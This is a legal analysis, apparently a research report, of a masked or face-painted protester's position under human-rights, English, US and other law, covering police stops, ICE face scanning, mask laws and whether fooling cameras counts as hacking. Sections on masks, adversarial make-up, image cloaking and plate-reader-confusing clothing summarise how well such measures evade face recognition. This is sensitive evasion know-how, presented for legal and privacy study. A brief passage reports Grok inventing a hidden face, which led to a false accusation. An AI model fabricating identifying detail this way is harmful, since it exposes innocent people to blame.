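The best authority for the marcher is General Comment 37, which the UN Human Rights Committee adopted in July 2020. The Committee's 18 independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds most states. A general comment explains how the Committee interprets the treaty. It carries weight with courts and governments but does not bind them as a judgment would.

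The Committee says people at a peaceful assembly may cover their faces as a form of expression, to avoid reprisals or to protect their privacy, "including in the context of new surveillance technologies". Governments should let them remain anonymous unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason, and should not treat a disguise as a sign of violent intent. People keep their right to privacy in a public assembly, and the Committee warns that face recognition may infringe it by picking individuals out of the crowd. It says independent bodies should oversee such surveillance.

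This covers the marcher's case almost exactly. The English offence is hard to reconcile with it, because the Committee looks first at each person's conduct, while an inspector's designation applies to everybody in the area. A government could reply that expected crime at a protest is a compelling reason. But if any expected offence were enough, the rule that anonymity is the norm would have little effect.

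Other bodies agree with the Committee. Whetton quotes guidelines from the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The guidelines oppose routine bans on face coverings where there is "no demonstrable evidence of imminent violence". Six UN special rapporteurs criticised the English proposal before it became law. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, questioned whether the proposal was necessary and proportionate.

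### S.A.S. v France

In *S.A.S. v France* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's 2010 ban on covering the face in public. The applicant, a young French Muslim who sometimes wore a niqab or burqa in public, argued that the law violated her rights to private life and religion. She said that nobody forced her to wear them and that she was willing to show her face at security checks.

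The Court accepted only one of France's arguments for the ban, that people in a shared public space need to be able to see one another's faces. France called this "living together", and the Court accepted it by 15 votes to 2 as part of protecting the rights of others. It noted the light penalty and gave France wide discretion on a question about which European societies disagree. It rejected the public safety argument because France had not shown a general threat that called for a ban, and could have required people to show their faces when a particular risk arose or an officer had to check an identity. It also refused to let the state invoke equality of the sexes against a practice that a woman defended as her own choice. The Court upheld similar Belgian bans in 2017.

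The two dissenting judges thought "living together" was far too vague. They wrote that nobody has a right to make contact with strangers who don't want it, and that private life includes a "right to be an outsider". Their view is more persuasive, because people in sunglasses and headphones avoid contact every day, and the government itself estimated that only about 1,900 women in France wore the full veil. The UN Committee also disagreed with the Court. In 2018, ruling on complaints by two women fined under the same law, it found that France had violated their freedom of religion and the ban on discrimination.

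### Why the two pull apart

General Comment 37 concerns political gatherings, where anonymity helps people speak because being identified can endanger their jobs or safety, whereas *S.A.S.* concerns ordinary streets and shops, where the Court treated showing one's face as something people owe one another. The Court also leaves states some room to decide contested social questions for themselves. It calls this room a "margin of appreciation", and the Committee does not recognise it.

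A masked marcher may have better protection during a protest than on the way home. The Strasbourg Court looks more closely at masks when they form part of a protest. In *Ibragimova v Russia* (2022), which Whetton discusses, it ruled for a woman whom Russia had punished for wearing a green balaclava at a peaceful solo demonstration in support of the punk group Pussy Riot, because the Russian courts had ignored what the balaclava meant. In *Russ v Germany* (2025), it ruled for a man convicted over a home-made visor with the words "smash capitalism" on it. Germany had argued that the visor had an "aggression-stimulating effect", but its courts had not properly examined whether it threatened anyone.

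Both protesters wore something with a message and she is wearing a plain scarf, so neither ruling settles her case. A defendant in England could still use them, along with *Glukhin*, where the Court found face recognition of a peaceful protester highly intrusive. British courts must take Strasbourg rulings into account under the Human Rights Act 1998, whereas General Comment 37 can only persuade them. The prosecution would cite *S.A.S.*, but the argument that won that case, that the ban helped strangers to live together, fits section 157 badly. Ministers defended the offence as a way of preventing crime and catching offenders, and France lost on that ground in the same 2014 judgment because it could not show a general threat.

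The "living together" argument for banning face coverings is about what people can see. If a marcher left her face uncovered except for a computed pattern on her cheeks that confused only facial recognition software, passers-by could still see her face, so a government that wanted to stop her would need another reason.

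## Can police treat hiding as suspicious, or make a person be scanned?

A marcher who lawfully turns away from a camera may still interest an officer who sees her do it. English and American law are fairly clear on whether avoiding a camera gives police a reason to stop her. Officers who stop her might also tell her to show her face or submit to a scan, and American law is unsettled on whether she must submit to the scan. Prosecutors have a lot of freedom to use her precautions as evidence of a crime.

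### Walking round the cameras in England

Essex Police (2026) tell their officers that a person's decision not to walk through the scanning zone of a live face recognition camera "does not in itself justify the use of a policing power". Avoiding the zone is not an offence, and officers cannot order anyone to enter it. A person whom officers approach after an alert does not commit an offence merely by failing to confirm their identity.

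In *Rice v Connolly* (1966), the High Court quashed the conviction of a man in Grimsby who had refused to give police his full name and address. The judges held that people may have a moral duty to help the police but generally have no legal duty to do so. One exception is that a uniformed officer can demand the name and address of someone he reasonably believes has behaved antisocially.

The words "in itself" give officers some discretion. Essex officers may still approach a person whose behaviour or presence gives them another reason for suspicion, so turning away could add to suspicion of someone who also matches a robber's description.

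Surrey and Sussex share a procedure with the same rule on avoidance. Sussex Police's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) For the Overt Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2025) also requires officers to choose sites where people can decide not to enter the zone, and rules out any site that "funnels the public" past the cameras. Essex planners, by contrast, should look for opportunities to "funnel or restrict the movement of people" within the zone, because a typical camera can handle only three or four people side by side. People can still avoid the Essex zone altogether, but funnelling makes it harder for someone who notices the cameras late to get out.

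A person can only avoid cameras she knows about. Essex Police normally announce deployments and put up signs, but they warn that "unduly extensive signage" may spoil an operation to find persistent offenders. Sussex Police can skip advance notice in exceptional cases. People are therefore least able to avoid the cameras when police most want to catch those who would try.

A force can rewrite these internal rules, but they still help someone who complains about a stop, because the officer would have to give another reason for it. Sussex commanders must record how many people their officers approached without an alert, and why. Those records could show whether officers are stopping people for avoiding the cameras.

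### What happened in Romford

The best-known English case predates both procedures. On 31 January 2019 the Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition outside Romford station in east London. A man saw the signs, pulled his jumper over the lower part of his face, put his head down and walked past. Police fined him £90. A BBC film crew recorded the incident, according to Tony Thompson's *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* (2019), a report in the police trade press.

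Both sides' accounts place the man's offence after police stopped him, so neither supports the headlines' suggestion that he was fined for hiding. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reports the account of Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch, who was there. She said a plainclothes officer followed him before a group of officers pulled him aside and demanded his identification, which he gave them. She said the officers became aggressive, he swore at them, and they fined him for swearing. The Romford Recorder's *Man fined after covering his face during police technology trial* reports that police said he had been acting suspiciously and that, after they stopped him, he "became aggressive and made threats".

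The reason they stopped him matters more. The police never publicly identified any suspicious behaviour on his part other than covering his face, and Carlo said there was none. The force had said beforehand that anyone who declined a scan would "not necessarily be viewed as suspicious", but told officers to use their judgment. Monitors saw officers stop others, including a student who had pulled up his hood. Big Brother Watch's *At Met Police facial recognition trial in Romford people stopped and searched* (2019) claims that officers searched some of the people they stopped, although the press accounts of the fined man don't mention a search.

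In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019), whom the force had allowed to observe its trials, criticised the practice of treating people as suspicious for avoiding a scan. The police had argued that people could choose whether to be scanned, but that choice means little if officers treat those who decline as suspects.

Under the Essex rule, officers could not have stopped the man in Romford just for covering his face. They could still have asked him questions, as they can ask anyone, but he would have been free to keep walking. Few people know that, and a person surrounded by officers may not feel free to leave.

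### Must she show her face?

Essex officers have no power to make someone cooperate with having her image captured unless they have grounds to arrest her or an inspector has authorised them to order people to remove masks. Since June 2026 they can also arrest people for covering their faces in areas designated because of a protest.

Once police have arrested someone, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 lets them photograph her without her consent and remove anything covering her face if she refuses to take it off. The same power applies to people who receive a penalty notice for disorder. The man in Romford, who was stopped because he didn't want a camera to record his face, received one, so police could lawfully have photographed him.

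A person whom officers have only stopped may get less protection in practice than she has on paper, as Shaun Thompson found when he declined to give fingerprints. Essex and Sussex police tell officers that an alert alone should not ordinarily be enough for an arrest, and that they should make further checks first.

### Reasonable suspicion in the United States

American police can talk to anyone in the street, but the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, limits when they can hold someone there. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police have needed "reasonable suspicion" to detain someone briefly, meaning specific facts that suggest the person is involved in crime. This is less than the "probable cause" they need for an arrest, but more than a hunch. The Supreme Court has refused to attach a percentage to either standard.

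In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), two El Paso officers saw Zackary Brown and another man walking away from each other in an alley in an area known for drugs. One officer thought the situation "looked suspicious", stopped Brown and asked who he was. Brown refused to answer and the officers arrested him, because Texas law then made it a crime to refuse to give one's name during a lawful stop. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction. The officers could not point to anything Brown had done that suggested a crime, so they had no right to stop him and he had no duty to identify himself.

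A woman who calmly turns her head away from a street camera is in much the same position. An officer who stops her for that alone has seen nothing criminal, and the neighbourhood's reputation doesn't make up for it.

Running from the police can help justify a stop. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), Sam Wardlow fled down an alley when he saw police cars arrive in a Chicago district with heavy drug dealing. Officers caught him, patted him down and found a loaded handgun. The Court ruled 5–4 that his unprovoked flight and the high-crime area together justified the stop. The majority called flight "certainly suggestive" of wrongdoing, while accepting that it proved nothing. It distinguished flight from refusing to cooperate and going about one's business, which the Court had already held could not by itself justify a detention.

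Crossing the road to avoid a camera looks more like going about one's business than like fleeing. But police tend to put cameras in high-crime areas, and a high-crime area is one of the two factors in *Wardlow*, so an officer would only need to describe the crossing as flight to have both. The closest comparison is a driver who turns off before a police checkpoint, and lower courts disagree about whether that alone justifies a stop.

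*Hiibel v. Sixth Judicial District Court of Nevada* (2004) began with a phone call reporting that a man had hit a woman in a truck. A deputy found Larry Hiibel standing by a truck that matched the description and asked him for identification 11 times, and he refused each time. A court fined him $250 under a Nevada law that requires people to identify themselves during a lawful stop. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4. The ruling lets a state punish a person for withholding their name, but only if the officer already has reasonable suspicion. Nevada's law didn't require Hiibel to produce a document, and the case did not involve showing one's face.

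If an officer's only reason for stopping the woman is that she avoided a camera, *Hiibel* does not entitle him to demand her name. If he has another reason, such as a witness's description, she may have to give it in a state with a stop-and-identify law.

Mask laws, however, can give police another basis for suspicion. In Virginia, for example, the marcher's scarf is itself evidence of a felony, so an officer could plausibly claim reasonable suspicion without relying on how she walked past a camera.

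### Should avoiding surveillance ever count?

Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, thinks courts and police make too much of evasion. In *Privacy Protests* (2013), she defines privacy protests as things people do to thwart government surveillance for reasons unrelated to crime. Her examples include paying cash, using prepaid phones, encrypting messages and wearing make-up that defeats face recognition. Criminals do many of the same things for different reasons, but an officer can't see a person's motives.

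Joh argues that officers fill this gap with the assumption that innocent people have nothing to hide. In 2011 New York police stopped people nearly 700,000 times and immediately released 88% of them. Officers cited "furtive movement" in just over half of the stops. Someone who dislikes being watched is especially likely to move this way, and may then irritate the officer by explaining why.

Joh accepts that evasion can be suspicious, and that a person who has skin grafted onto her fingertips is probably a fugitive. But she proposes that judges defer less readily to police intuition, require officers to check innocent explanations where they can, and recognise that evasion may indicate a wish for privacy as much as guilt. She also wants police departments to give officers data on how often their methods find criminals.

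Evasion can be informative even if most people who do it are innocent, because wanted people have a stronger reason to avoid police cameras. Suppose 13,000 people approach a camera, about the average for a London deployment, and ten of them are wanted. If half of those ten avoid the camera, the chance that a person who avoids it is wanted depends on how many other people also avoid it, as the table shows using invented avoidance rates.

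| Other people who avoid the camera | Wanted avoiders | Other avoiders | Chance that an avoider is wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 13 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 130 | 4% |
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 650 | Less than 1% |

In the middle row, avoiding the camera makes someone nearly 50 times as likely to be wanted as a random passer-by. The reply is right about that, but an officer who stopped every avoider would still stop 26 innocent people for each wanted one. Avoidance alone is a poor basis for detaining anyone, though it could reasonably add weight to other evidence.

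The example also supports Joh's argument in a way that her article does not spell out. Avoiding cameras becomes weaker evidence of guilt as more innocent people do it, and police encourage this when they tell the public that people are free to avoid the cameras. Nobody seems to have measured how often avoiders are guilty, so an officer who claims from experience that they usually are is probably relying on the cases he remembers.

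### Face scans by US immigration officers

Immigration officers in the United States can identify people without asking them anything. Agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph a person and search for their face in government databases. If there is no match, an agent can photograph the person's fingerprints. According to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), agents have used the app on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants.

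ICE's position is that people cannot refuse to be scanned by its facial recognition app. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* first reported this from a February 2025 document in which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, assessed the app's effect on privacy. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes the document as stating that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent". The government keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of citizens and those that match nobody. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reports that DHS justifies scanning citizens on the grounds that agents don't know a person's citizenship when they first meet her. When asked about its use of the technology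 in October 2025, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny" its methods.

The document describes the agency's practice. It is not a statute and does not make refusal a crime. No federal law makes it a crime just to look away from an agent's phone or cover one's face with a hand. But if she pushes the phone away or struggles, prosecutors could charge her with forcibly resisting a federal officer. Agents also need reasonable suspicion to detain her, whatever the document says about scanning. In September 2025 the Supreme Court made that protection look weaker by letting the government resume broad immigration stops in Los Angeles while a lawsuit continued.

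It is harder to say whether the scan itself needs any justification. The government can cite *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), in which the Supreme Court remarked that nobody can reasonably expect that "his face will be a mystery to the world". On this view, an agent who photographs a bare face in the street has not searched anyone. Opponents can reply that the Court was discussing what a face looks like, not the name and immigration record that software can now attach to it. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court accepted a similar argument about phone location records and held that police generally need a warrant to get them, even though a phone company already has them. The Court has not yet applied that reasoning to faces.

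A scan also undermines the protections in *Brown*. In Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*, Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed out that a person can stay silent when an officer asks for papers, but with face recognition "your options are diminished". The right against self-incrimination would not help much either, because the Supreme Court has long held that it covers what people communicate, not their physical features.

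Illinois and Chicago challenged immigration agents' use of biometric scanning on 12 January 2026, as part of a wider lawsuit over immigration raids. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* summarises the case, and the complaint, State of Illinois' *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), devotes a section to the "Biometric Scanning Policy". The plaintiffs argue that federal law allows agents to collect biometrics inside the country only after the government has begun proceedings to remove a person. Agents scan first and look for a legal basis afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. ABC7 Chicago's *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* reports one such incident in Aurora, Illinois. If the plaintiffs win on this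 point, agents would lose the authority to scan most people in the street, so it would matter less whether an individual can refuse.

Other lawsuits concern what happens to the information afterwards. EPIC's *Privacy Rights Advocates Challenge Trump-Vance Administration's Secret Tracking of People* describes a claim by people who had watched immigration officers at work. They say that DHS identified and tracked them, then retaliated by revoking their membership of Global Entry, a fast-track border scheme. They rely on the Privacy Act, which mostly forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. Kimery (2026) reports in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* that court records from a Maine case show how ICE's files on a person can be used in border screening. Someone who cannot refuse a scan may therefore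 still have a legal claim over the record it creates.

Officers' reliance on a match is also disputed. The senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee has said ICE officials told the committee that they treat a Mobile Fortify match as "definitive", even when a birth certificate contradicts it. That is hard to reconcile with a November 2026 federal ruling in Kentucky, in the case of a man whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a wrong match. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and allowed the man's claim against the detective to proceed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind ICE in other states, but its reasoning does not depend on which app produced the match.

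As in England, the government can take much more from people who have been arrested. In *Maryland v. King* (2013) the Supreme Court upheld taking DNA from people arrested for serious crimes. On 6 May 2026, protesters arrested at an ICE detention centre in Broadview, Illinois, sued over the indefinite storage of their DNA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Briggs v. Mullin*.

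### Concealment as evidence at trial

Evidence that is too weak to justify a stop can still be admissible at trial. Under the federal rules of evidence, a fact is relevant if it makes any point that matters in the case even slightly more likely. A judge may exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, but judges admit much of this evidence.

Courts have disagreed about whether encryption suggests wrongdoing. In *State v. Levie* (2005), a Minnesota appeals court held that an encryption program on a defendant's computer was "at least somewhat relevant" to charges involving photographs of a child. Joh cites *United States v. Cotterman* (2013), in which a federal appeals court ruled that password-protected files could contribute to reasonable suspicion. A year earlier, another federal appeals court had observed that a vault can hold incriminating documents,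 but its existence doesn't mean that it does. This view is sounder where encryption is the only evidence, particularly now that ordinary phones encrypt their contents by default.

Dark clothing poses a similar problem at protests. Police in Washington DC arrested more than 200 people on the day of Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017, after some members of a crowd dressed in black smashed windows. At the first trial, prosecutors argued that the group had planned a riot and that its matching clothes helped the vandals hide. They did not allege that any of the six defendants had broken anything themselves. The jury acquitted all six in December 2017, and prosecutors dropped the last cases the following July.

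On the night of 4 July 2025, a group gathered outside the Prairieland Detention Center, an immigration jail in Alvarado, Texas. They set off fireworks, some of them vandalised vehicles and a building, and a gunman wounded a police officer. Defence lawyers said the group had come to demonstrate noisily in support of the detainees. Prosecutors called the defendants an antifa cell and presented their black clothing, signal-blocking phone bags and encrypted, self-deleting messages as signs that they had planned an attack.

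In March 2026 a federal jury in Fort Worth convicted eight people of providing material support to terrorists, which carries up to 15 years in prison. It convicted one of them, Benjamin Song, of attempted murder for the shooting, but acquitted the others who faced that charge. It also convicted a ninth defendant, who had not been at the jail, of concealing documents after he moved a box of political pamphlets.

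The verdict shows that prosecutors can use ordinary privacy measures, such as black clothes and a phone bag, to connect people who did not shoot anyone to a plan. It doesn't show that a jury will treat those measures alone as proof of terrorism, because this jury also heard about rifles, body armour, fireworks and a wounded officer, and jurors don't explain which evidence persuaded them. If somebody near a peaceful marcher turns violent, a prosecutor could make similar use of the fact that she left her phone at home and wore a plain dark scarf. Her best protection is evidence from before the march that she had an innocent reason, such as a message telling a friend that she doesn't want her employer to recognise her. She may no longer have that message if she set her messages to delete themselves.

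## Does fooling the machine work, and is it an offence?

Face recognition software can still identify a marcher whose scarf breaks a mask law. If she paints an adversarial pattern on her cheeks instead, the software may fail even though passers-by can see her face. How often either happens depends on the software, which has improved quickly. Several laws unrelated to masks, including hacking laws, may also apply to her.

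### Masks and scarves

In July 2020 researchers at NIST, the US government's measurement institute, tested 89 commercial face-recognition algorithms written before the pandemic. They drew nine kinds of mask onto photographs from a set of about six million, then had each algorithm compare a masked face with an unmasked photograph of the same person. Without masks, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3% of people. With masks, they failed on about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms failed on 20% to 50%.

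Developers adapted within months. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*, published that December, some had cut their errors tenfold, and the best algorithms failed on between 2.4% and 5% of masked faces. By December 2023 the best failure rate was 0.60% with a mask and 0.13% without. Neurotechnology, whose own product came third, gives these figures in *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, its summary of NIST's continuing test. The threshold allowed only about one false match in a million comparisons between strangers.

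These tests made recognition easier than it is in the street, because the masks were drawings and the stored pictures were good visa photographs. Each test also compared only two faces, whereas a police camera in London checks a passer-by, often at an awkward angle, against a list of about 15,000 people. A scarf therefore probably protects a marcher better in the street than the 0.60% figure suggests, and a balaclava with sunglasses protects her better still. The scarf's protection may not last, however, because stored pictures can be searched again as the software improves.

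Covered faces can also cause other people to be misidentified. NIST found that when both photographs showed masked faces, most algorithms wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times as often as when the stored face was bare. Police who put a picture of a masked suspect on a watchlist would therefore risk stopping other people in masks. In early 2026, after a masked immigration agent killed a civilian in Minnesota, somebody used the chatbot Grok to "remove" the mask from his picture. Grok had to invent the hidden part of the face, and an image search on the result led people to falsely accuse the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*.

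### Painted faces

The best-known make-up designs come from CV Dazzle, a project that the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 to stop the software of the time from detecting faces in pictures. These designs no longer work well. Noever and McKee (2024), in *Novel AI Camera Camouflage*, report that a modern commercial service detected the face in every older design they showed it, including one from CV Dazzle. They propose a subtler design, but tested it only on still pictures and relied heavily on a face detector that they admit is outdated.

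Some people wear the make-up anyway. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walked through London in it mainly to protest against police face recognition. An American court might well find a message in that protest, but would struggle to find one in wearing a plain scarf.

The most careful recent test is *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), by Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg, with funding from the country's army. They painted patterns on 20 volunteers, took 1,120 photographs and ran ten recognition models on them. Without paint, the models recognised the volunteers 99.5% of the time on average. A random pattern lowered this to 94.9% and the best computed pattern to 80.2%. Results varied widely between models, with two older ones falling to around half and five of the ten staying above 90%.

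The same pattern had worked far better on a computer. When the researchers used an image generator to add it to existing photographs, average recognition fell to 26%. Other designs tested only on a screen will probably also work much less well when worn.

Even the best of these results would not protect a marcher who passes several cameras. If the police used the weakest of the ten models, which still recognised painted faces 48.7% of the time, and each camera's result were independent, her chance of passing five cameras unrecognised would be less than 4%. Against an average model, it would be about one in 3,000. Her true chances are somewhat better, because results from the same face in the same paint are not independent.

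However, several volunteers found that their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suspect that patterns would work better when software has to search a huge database, because it then needs a strict threshold to avoid false matches. They recommend the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more costly, but say that covering the face gives simpler and stronger anonymity.

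### Cloaked photographs

Image cloaking tools such as Fawkes work at an earlier stage, on the photographs that companies collect for their databases. They did well against the software of their time. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. A standard model misidentified people 55% to 77% of the time if they had cloaked all their online pictures, and 8% of the time otherwise.

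They then showed two ways for a company to undo the protection. It can run the public tool on other people's photographs and train its software on the results, which brought the error rate for cloaked users down to that of the average user. It can also wait for newer models. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and failed against a model from March 2021. LowKey failed against a face recogniser that the researchers built from a general image model released in the same month as LowKey.

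This is hard to fix because a marcher has to choose her cloak before she posts a picture, and she can't change it once a company has copied the picture. The company can choose its software later and run it on everything it has collected. A better cloak next year would not help with last year's pictures. In one experiment, people who cloaked half their photographs with an old version of Fawkes and half with a new one had almost no protection (the recognition software had a 6% error rate).

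Most people have also already posted uncloaked pictures, and a single one greatly weakened the tools. Cloaking may even draw attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that spotted cloaked pictures with 99.8% precision, and they warn that police might target people who use the tools. They conclude that only legislation can protect people.

Supporters of cloaking have since made more modest claims. In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) produced filters that look like ordinary Instagram effects, and participants in their 630-user study preferred them to earlier cloaks. The filters matched or beat Fawkes and LowKey against open-source models. Lagogiannis and colleagues accept that obfuscation may only buy time. That could be enough for someone who fears a campaign to name protesters this month, but it would do little for someone worried about what an employer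 will find in a database in ten years.

### Do mask laws cover patterns?

Legislators wrote mask laws with human observers in mind, so the laws fit facial recognition poorly. Wearing a scarf over the face can meet every element of Virginia's offence even if police software identifies the wearer within seconds.

Better software also weakens both sides of the constitutional argument over mask bans. If police can identify most masked people, a state has less need to make everyone show their faces. But a marcher who obeys the ban then gives up less anonymity, at least from police cameras.

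Whether a mask law covers face paint depends on its wording. New York's old ban, for example, covered people disguised by "facial alteration", which would have included make-up. The example in the table is a marcher who has painted a computer-generated pattern on her face and whose friends can still recognise her.

| Law | Relevant wording | Would it cover her? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | A device that hides or covers a substantial portion of the face so as to conceal identity | Doubtful, since people can still see who she is |
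| North Carolina | A device that disguises the face so as to conceal identity | More likely, because paint can disguise a face without covering it |
| North Dakota | Covering any part of the face with intent to conceal identity, in a group with others whose faces are partly covered | Possibly, because her intent counts even if the pattern fails |
| California | A mask, "false whiskers, or any personal disguise", worn to evade recognition for an offence | Yes, but only if she commits an offence |
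| England and Wales, 2026 | An "item" that conceals identity, in a designated area | Unclear, because paint may not be an item |
| Germany, federal act | A get-up that can prevent identification and is meant to | Probably, if the pattern works |

The argument that she wanted to hide only from software does little for a marcher in a scarf, but it is much stronger for one in face paint. American courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and few people would say that a woman whom everybody recognises has concealed her identity. A prosecutor could answer that police now identify people mainly by computer, and that she meant to prevent that. I expect most judges would find that this stretches a law about hoods too far, though the North Dakota wording gives the prosecutor a real chance.

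Germany's wording makes effectiveness part of the offence, so a defendant could argue that her precaution did not work. She could, for example, call an expert to say that five of ten models would have recognised her anyway.

### Is deceiving a camera hacking?

Two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, might apply. One is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other is knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Courts treat nearly every internet-connected device as a computer under the Act, so a recognition camera would almost certainly count.

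Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, imagine a shoplifter whose make-up makes a shop's cameras identify her as someone else but does not fool the staff. She is guilty of theft, but Calo and colleagues find plausible arguments both for and against treating the make-up as a separate computer crime.

A prosecutor could argue that she transmitted false information to the camera and impaired the system. The best precedent is *United States v. Mitra* (2005), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had jammed a police radio network with his own signal. The court accepted that the signal was a transmission and that the radio system was a computer. Calo and colleagues note that judges tend to read the Act broadly when public safety is at stake.

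The shoplifter's lawyer could cite *United States v. Kane*, about a gambler who found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The judge agreed that the machine was a computer under the Act but refused to call this hacking, because the gambler had not bypassed any security. The shoplifter hasn't bypassed any either, since she showed the camera a face, which it was there to record.

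Calo and colleagues worry most about a precedent from a more dangerous case. If someone defaced a stop sign so that driverless cars sped through it, a court would probably want to convict, and might hold that altering what a sensor detects is a transmission. The same reasoning would apply to a traveller whose make-up confuses airport cameras. The Act also punishes attempts, so she might be guilty of trying to deceive every camera she passed. But ordinary criminal law already punishes people who tamper with road signs and endanger drivers, so prosecutors don't need the hacking law for the stop sign, and judges who want to avoid the precedent can easily do so.

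Two years later, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) were more definite about the same law in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. They considered people who send misleading inputs to a commercial recognition service and concluded that merely causing a wrong answer breaks neither part of the Act. The sender gets past no technical barrier, and the system works as well afterwards as before. A masked or painted marcher is in an even safer position, because she has no account with the police system and has not agreed to any terms of use.

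Courts disagreed at the time over whether breaking a computer owner's rules was enough to exceed authorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to say no, and it largely did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. The justices ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the hacking law, because he was allowed to use the database, even though his reason was improper.

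That ruling did not concern the damage offence, which is the greater risk for anyone who corrupts a system's data. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that poisoning, the deliberate contamination of a system's training data, probably does break the Act because it impairs the system's integrity. Smart mentions a shop called Adversarial Fashion, which sells clothes with designs that plate readers mistake for number plates, so each passing wearer adds junk records to the database. Adding junk records is closer to damage than wearing a pattern that only keeps the wearer's own face from matching. But a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that walking past a plate reader in these clothes counts as transmitting something.

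There seems to be no reported prosecution in the United States or Britain for hacking by wearing a pattern. Wenger and colleagues called the legal implications of anti-recognition tools "yet-unknown" in 2021, and they remain largely untested in court.

Other countries have broader wording. Kieran Tranter, a law professor in Queensland, says in Science Times' *Hackers Tricked a Tesla* (2019) that Australia's criminal code may also cover people who tamper with a system's inputs. England's Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes an unauthorised act "in relation to a computer" by someone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data. Read literally, that might cover a marcher whose cap is meant to spoil police scans. She would answer that walking down a street in a cap is not an act in relation to a computer. It would also be odd for police to prosecute her for spoiling a scan when their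 own procedures accept that she can refuse to walk through the zone.

### Number plates

Motorists have much less freedom to hide from machines than pedestrians do. Florida law forbids drivers to put any coating, cover or other material on a number plate that interferes with its "detectability" or with "the ability to record" its details. This was a traffic violation until 1 October 2025, when doing it knowingly became a misdemeanor, with up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine.

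The same change created offences covering devices that hide a plate or make it hard to record. Buying or possessing one can also lead to 60 days in jail, and making or selling one can lead to a year. Using one to commit a crime or escape afterwards is a felony, with up to five years in prison. An adversarial pattern that stopped a plate reader from reading a plate would almost certainly be illegal, even if any officer could still read it. No American mask law protects machine perception of people in this way.

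The law caused confusion at first, because car dealers fit decorative frames that cover the edges of plates. Police in Davie, Florida, arrested a man over the frame on a rental car, then admitted they should not have. The state's motor vehicle department has since said that a frame is acceptable if the number and the registration sticker are visible.

There are good reasons to treat a car differently from a face. States issue number plates specifically so that people can identify vehicles. Cars kill people, and the plate a witness saw may be the only way to trace the car after a hit-and-run. Drivers can also avoid having their plates read by leaving the car at home. American judges have long held that people can expect little privacy in the details of a car, partly because governments regulate cars heavily.

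These reasons date from a time when somebody had to look at a plate and write it down. A network of plate readers can record where a car goes every day, including which meetings and clinics it parks outside. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts' highest court accepted that a dense enough network could need constitutional limits, but found that four cameras on two bridges did not.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation has supported bills that would let owners cover the plates of parked cars. California's Senate rejected one in 2018. The idea is sensible, because a parked car can't hit anyone, and police could lift the cover to check the plate.

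### Detectors, jammers and lasers

American law on speed traps treats receiving a signal differently from sending one. A radar detector only listens for police radar and warns the driver. Every state but Virginia allows detectors in private cars, and Washington DC bans them. A radar jammer transmits a signal to stop the radar from getting a reading, and federal law forbids selling or using one.

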